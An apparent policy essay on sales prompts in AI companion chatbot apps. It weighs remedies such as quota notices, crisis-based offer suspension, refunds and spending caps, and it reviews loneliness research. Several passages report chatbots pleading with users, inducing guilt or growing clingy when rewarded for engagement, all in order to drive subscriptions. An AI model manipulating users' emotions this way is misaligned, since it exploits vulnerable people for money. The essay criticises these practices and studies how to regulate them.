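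Apple's brief also suggests a way around the problem. It contrasts Apple's case with an earlier one in which the Ninth Circuit let a city penalize rental websites for processing bookings of unlicensed homes. The websites could comply by checking each address against a government list. A state could give the stores a list of companion apps that a court had found to use unlawful sales prompts, and the stores could stop processing those apps' payments without reading any conversations.

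## How could these prompts be made fair, and at what cost?

Remedies range in strictness from changing when and how an app asks for money to forbidding some sales. A prompt can reach an upset user by coincidence, through an event trigger, in the model's own output or through deliberate targeting, and most remedies block only some of these routes. Refunds and spending caps block none of them, but they limit how much money a user can lose through a bad decision.

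| Remedy | Route it affects | Who proposes it | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quota before it runs out | Coincidence: the limit is no longer a surprise | Joshi and colleagues want companies to disclose each plan's limits before sign-up | ChatGPT has counted down messages on its stronger model |
| Keep sales out of the bot's voice | Model output | Atleson, in his FTC blog post, and Joshi and colleagues oppose emotional versions | OpenAI separates ads from replies; no known rule in companion apps |
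| Let a conversation finish before an offer | Coincidence and event triggers | Extends a call by Joshi and colleagues for natural breaks | No known example |
| Suspend offers after signs of crisis | All four, if the software notices | British gambling rules offer a model | OpenAI does this for advertisers' ads, but has published no such rule for its own upgrades |
| Cooling-off period and easy refunds | None; reverses the purchase | EU law | Required in the EU, with exceptions |
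| Cap spending | None; limits the loss | Gambling regulators | No known cap for adult chatbot users |
| Ban purchases framed as needed to keep the relationship | Model output and some event triggers | Washington State; Joshi and colleagues as a design rule | Washington, for minors only, from January 2027 |

### A count before the limit

In the imaginary app with 50 free messages, the company could, at almost no cost, display a notice outside the chat after message 40 that the user has 10 left and will get more at 6:00 a.m. She would still reach the limit, but she could use the last messages to end the conversation, or text a friend before it gets too late.

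Joshi and colleagues also suggest showing users simple summaries of how long and how often they chat, which might help someone who loses track of time. But a count can easily become a way to sell something. They criticize the "pushy and forceful language" of the upgrade pitch in ChatGPT's countdown. The count should therefore not include an offer. Some people will find a countdown stressful, so the app could let them hide it.

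### Taking the sale out of the bot's voice

A company could instruct its model never to bring up prices or plans, and filter out any mention of them before a reply reaches the user. If a user asked about a subscription, the app would show a fixed screen outside the chat. Under this design, when Jonathan Gavalas allegedly asked Gemini about upgrading for "true AI companionship", he would have seen a product page that listed the features, with nothing to encourage his hope of companionship.

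A filter for prices would miss a character that begs the user to stay just before an ordinary paywall appears. Hiniker and colleagues describe a possible case in which the chatbot expresses a need for company that the user can satisfy only by talking to it, and the app puts further conversation behind a paywall or a series of advertisements. The company would therefore have to check the messages leading up to an offer as well as the offer itself.

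Joshi and colleagues want users to be able to report guilt-inducing replies inside the app, and want companies to publish their models' scores on tests of flattery and emotional reinforcement. Hiniker and colleagues propose testing chatbots regularly for the kinds of manipulation and insecure attachment that psychologists recognize in human relationships. Neither test would catch every bad reply, but a company that ran them could no longer claim not to know how often its characters plead with users.

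The company would lose whatever sales the pleas produced, which may not be many, since pleading put people off in De Freitas's experiments. Users who enjoy the fiction might dislike a system message interrupting it, but a limit notice already does that.

### Waiting for a pause

An app could also delay the offer until the user has been silent for 20 minutes, or give her ten more messages before stopping the conversation. But many chatbots rarely let a conversation end. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often praise a question, answer it and then ask something that invites another reply. If the bot kept doing this during the ten extra messages, the user would reach the paywall in the middle of a later exchange.

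The bot would have to help the user finish the conversation before the message quota runs out. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a goodbye gracefully and leave users room for a life outside the relationship. They also note that people in loving partnerships don't end every turn with a question. The same behavior would suit the last few messages of a quota.

Giving ten extra messages to a user who reaches a 50-message limit would mean generating up to 20 percent more replies for that user that day. A company that could not afford this could end ordinary conversation at message 40 and reserve the last ten messages for closing it. The free allowance would still be 50 messages, though some users would resent having to wind down early.

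### Suspending offers after signs of crisis

Unlike the earlier remedies, suspending offers during a crisis requires a company to know how a user feels. Software must first decide which conversations show a crisis, and it will often be wrong.

Take one million conversations, of which 1 percent involve acute distress. The company's detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

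| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In acute distress | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not in acute distress | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15 percent of the flags are correct, and a narrower definition of crisis would lower that share. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users discuss suicidal planning or intent. If the same percentage of conversations qualified as crises, fewer than 3 percent of the flags would be correct.

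As with the gambling tools, the harm a flag does depends on how the app responds to it. If the app paused upgrade offers for two days but kept the subscription available in the settings, most of the 49,500 people wrongly flagged would never notice. If it ended every flagged conversation, it would interrupt those 49,500 people for no reason and abandon 9,000 others when they were in distress. If it called the emergency services, it would send them to the wrong person more than five times for every correct call.

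A company should therefore set a low threshold for withholding offers and a much higher one for anything intrusive. A stricter setting might catch only half of the distressed conversations but wrongly flag just 0.1 percent of the others. It would flag 5,000 conversations correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 83 percent of its flags would be right, which could justify a human review. It would also miss the other 5,000 distressed conversations, so it should not replace the looser setting for offers.

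If the app withholds the offer, users still reach the limit, and a distressed user might be more upset by being cut off than by seeing a price. The app could give every flagged conversation 20 extra messages without explaining why. If conversations averaged 50 messages, this would increase the total number of messages by about 2.3 percent at most. The 1,000 distressed people whom the detector missed would still see the standard prompt, which is a good reason to make that prompt a plain limit notice for everybody.

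#### The data this creates

A detector creates a new and sensitive record. Someone who obtained a company's raw chats would have to search them for signs of grief, but a list of flagged accounts would identify the grieving users immediately. A hacker could steal the list, a court could demand it, or a buyer could acquire it in bankruptcy. The company could also use the flag to make offers when users are grieving instead of withholding them.

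Companies already hold much of the underlying information. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's comfort with disclosing personal matters averaged 68 on a 100-point scale across all versions of the chatbot, including the cold and formal ones. Banning detectors would leave those disclosures on the company's servers, although creating another record could still do harm.

A law could allow companies to use the flag only for safety and for suppressing offers, and require them to delete it from the user's account when the suspension ends. Joshi and colleagues similarly recommend that chatbot companies collect only the data the requested service needs and limit how long they keep it. A small company that didn't want to run a detector could apply the lighter remedies to all users.

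#### Who would pay for free users

Every lost sale leaves less money to support free users. Even large companies face this pressure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights links OpenAI's move into advertising to internal documents that reportedly projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. A company facing strict rules could shrink or end its free plan. Those who lost access would include people who cannot afford $9.99 a month, some of whom may have few people to talk to.

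In the example, the company flags 5.85 percent of conversations. If those conversations produce sales at the average rate and a two-day delay loses a fifth of those sales, suspending offers would reduce total sales by roughly 1.2 percent. The loss would be greater if upset users send more messages and reach the limit more often, as in the earlier quota example, or if distress makes them more likely to buy.

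A large loss would mean that the company depended on selling to people in distress, whose payments funded everyone else's free conversations. It would be fairer to spread the cost through a slightly higher price, a smaller quota for everyone or labeled advertising outside sensitive conversations. Some of these choices would leave free users worse off. But a company that threatened to end free access over a two-day delay would have to explain why the delay would cost it so much.

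### Refunds and spending caps

A cooling-off period, like the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal, protects people whom detection misses, because they can cancel for any reason. Many people who regret a purchase never ask for a refund, so an app could offer one. The afternoon after a late-night purchase, it could send a plain message, outside the character's voice, with one button to keep the subscription and another to cancel it for a refund.

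Some customers would use the service heavily for 13 days and then cancel. Charging for the days used would deter most of them. As with the British cooling-off period, users who are attached to the chatbot might not cancel.

Spending caps help people who buy message packs, in-app currency or card draws, because the total they can spend, unlike the price of a flat subscription, has no limit. Gambling trials suggest that inviting people to choose their own limits does little, so a useful cap would apply by default. With a default cap of $50 a month on extras, the man who reportedly spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend would have needed more than 16 years to spend that much.

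Adults can reasonably object that their spending is their own business. A company could let them raise the spending cap after a day's wait, so they would still have the choice but couldn't raise it on impulse late at night. The cost would fall mainly on companies that earn a lot from a few heavy spenders. Some users would evade the cap by switching apps.

### Banning payment to keep a relationship

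Washington's ban on asking minors to pay to keep a relationship going could be extended to adults. It would then prohibit in-character sales appeals without requiring proof that the user was upset or would otherwise have waited until morning to buy. Joshi and colleagues advise companies not to mention the bond or imply a loss of intimacy when promoting an upgrade, renewal or purchase. The advice rightly includes renewals, because a user has more to lose after a year than on the first night.

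The prompts that are hard to make fair are the truthful ones. An app might warn a subscriber that it will delete her companion's memories 30 days after she stops paying. She needs to know this, but the warning also pressures her to renew. The pressure comes from the deletion itself, so banning emotional wording would not remove it. The law could instead require the company to keep the memories longer or let her export them for free. Joshi and colleagues already recommend a right to export chatbot data.

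Replika charges users to make their companion a romantic partner, so a rule against selling any part of a relationship would ban much of its business. A narrower rule could let a company describe and sell a new feature but forbid it to suggest that an existing relationship will end or suffer unless the user pays.

Hiniker and colleagues go further, arguing that companies should never design for attachment for its own sake or train chatbots to maximize it, and that chatbots should routinely guide people back toward other people. They suggest a "hive mind", in which a user talks to a team of chatbots and is less likely to become attached to one. This approach would weaken nearly every sales tactic that relies on a bond, but it would also take away what many customers are paying for.

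### What adults would lose

Whether such a restriction is worthwhile depends partly on how much companions help users. They do seem to reduce loneliness over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after talking to either the chatbot or the stranger. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among people who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing comprehension checks, which left only 54 in the chatbot group, but the results were similar when most of the excluded participants were included.

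They then had 314 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average, participants were 6 points less lonely after each conversation than before it. But loneliness also gradually fell over the week in a control group that only answered the daily questions, and the gap between the groups did not grow. The chatbot therefore provided relief after each session, but there was no evidence that the benefit built up over the week.

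In another experiment, a caring companion reduced loneliness by almost 9 points, while a formal assistant running on the same model reduced it by 2. Feeling heard explained much of the difference, so a rule that made every chatbot cold would remove something people value. A rule about sales could preserve that warmth, because the companion in these experiments made people feel heard without ever asking them for money.

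Longer studies are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The comparison may favor people somewhat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

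Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health after four weeks between people who had used friendlier chatbots and people who had used colder ones. Friendlier chatbots slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect faded over the month. Participants who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. All participants used a chatbot, so these comparisons cannot show how they would have fared without one.

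For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more heavily engaged reported lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small. Chatbots may have displaced human company, or people whose social lives were shrinking may have turned to chatbots more. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, which also makes the result less certain.

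One experiment offers indirect evidence about breaks from AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and the difference was still present two weeks after the break ended. That group also saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. But 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and all of them had agreed to stop in return for payment, unlike a user cut off by a paywall on the night of a breakup.

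The short-term relief is a good reason to keep selling subscriptions to adults, including unhappy ones. It does much less to justify letting a character plead for the sale, since an adult who values her companion can still buy the same plan from a plain notice, or from the settings two days later.

### The records a regulator would need

A regulator enforcing any of these rules would need internal records, including some that the FTC's 2025 orders did not request:

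| Record | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|
| The time of every offer, with the user's message count and remaining quota | Whether the offer came at the usual limit or earlier |
| The rule or software that triggered it, and the data that software used | Whether the content of messages influenced the timing |
| The exact wording, including the bot's last few replies | Whether the character helped make the sale |
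| Every sales experiment, including versions the company rejected | Whether the company tested emotional appeals and what it learned |
| Purchases, refunds and early cancellations, by user state | Whether distressed users bought more and regretted it more |
| Changes to the model, its instructions and its training goals | Whether pleas became more common after an update |

The records must include conversations in which no offer appeared, because a count of offers means little without them. Suppose an app shows an offer in 2 percent of calm conversations and 8 percent of distressed ones. The difference could reflect targeting, but the message limit explains all of it if offers appear only there and the same percentages of conversations reach it. If only 5 percent of distressed conversations reach the limit, something else triggered the remaining offers, and the record of triggers should show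 what.

Breaking down purchases by users' emotional state would also reveal the company's incentives. If 3 percent of offers led to a sale in distressed conversations and 1 percent did in calm ones, software designed to maximize sales could increase them by shifting offers toward distressed conversations. A regulator could check for this shift by comparing the timing of offers before and after each update. It could also ask whether the company had rewarded the model for longer conversations or more subscriptions. Hiniker and colleagues expect such rewards to encourage clinginess and staged arguments.

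These checks conflict with the advice to delete the distress flag quickly. The company could resolve most of the conflict by labeling each offer "distressed", "not distressed" or "uncertain" and storing the label without the user's name or the text of her messages. The bot's replies may repeat what she wrote, so the company could keep a small sample of them and remove identifying details.

The labels would come from the company's own detector, and a company with something to hide could choose one that rarely detected distress. An independent auditor would therefore need to test the detector on conversations that users had agreed to share. The auditor could also compare the offers shown to paired test accounts with the company's records.
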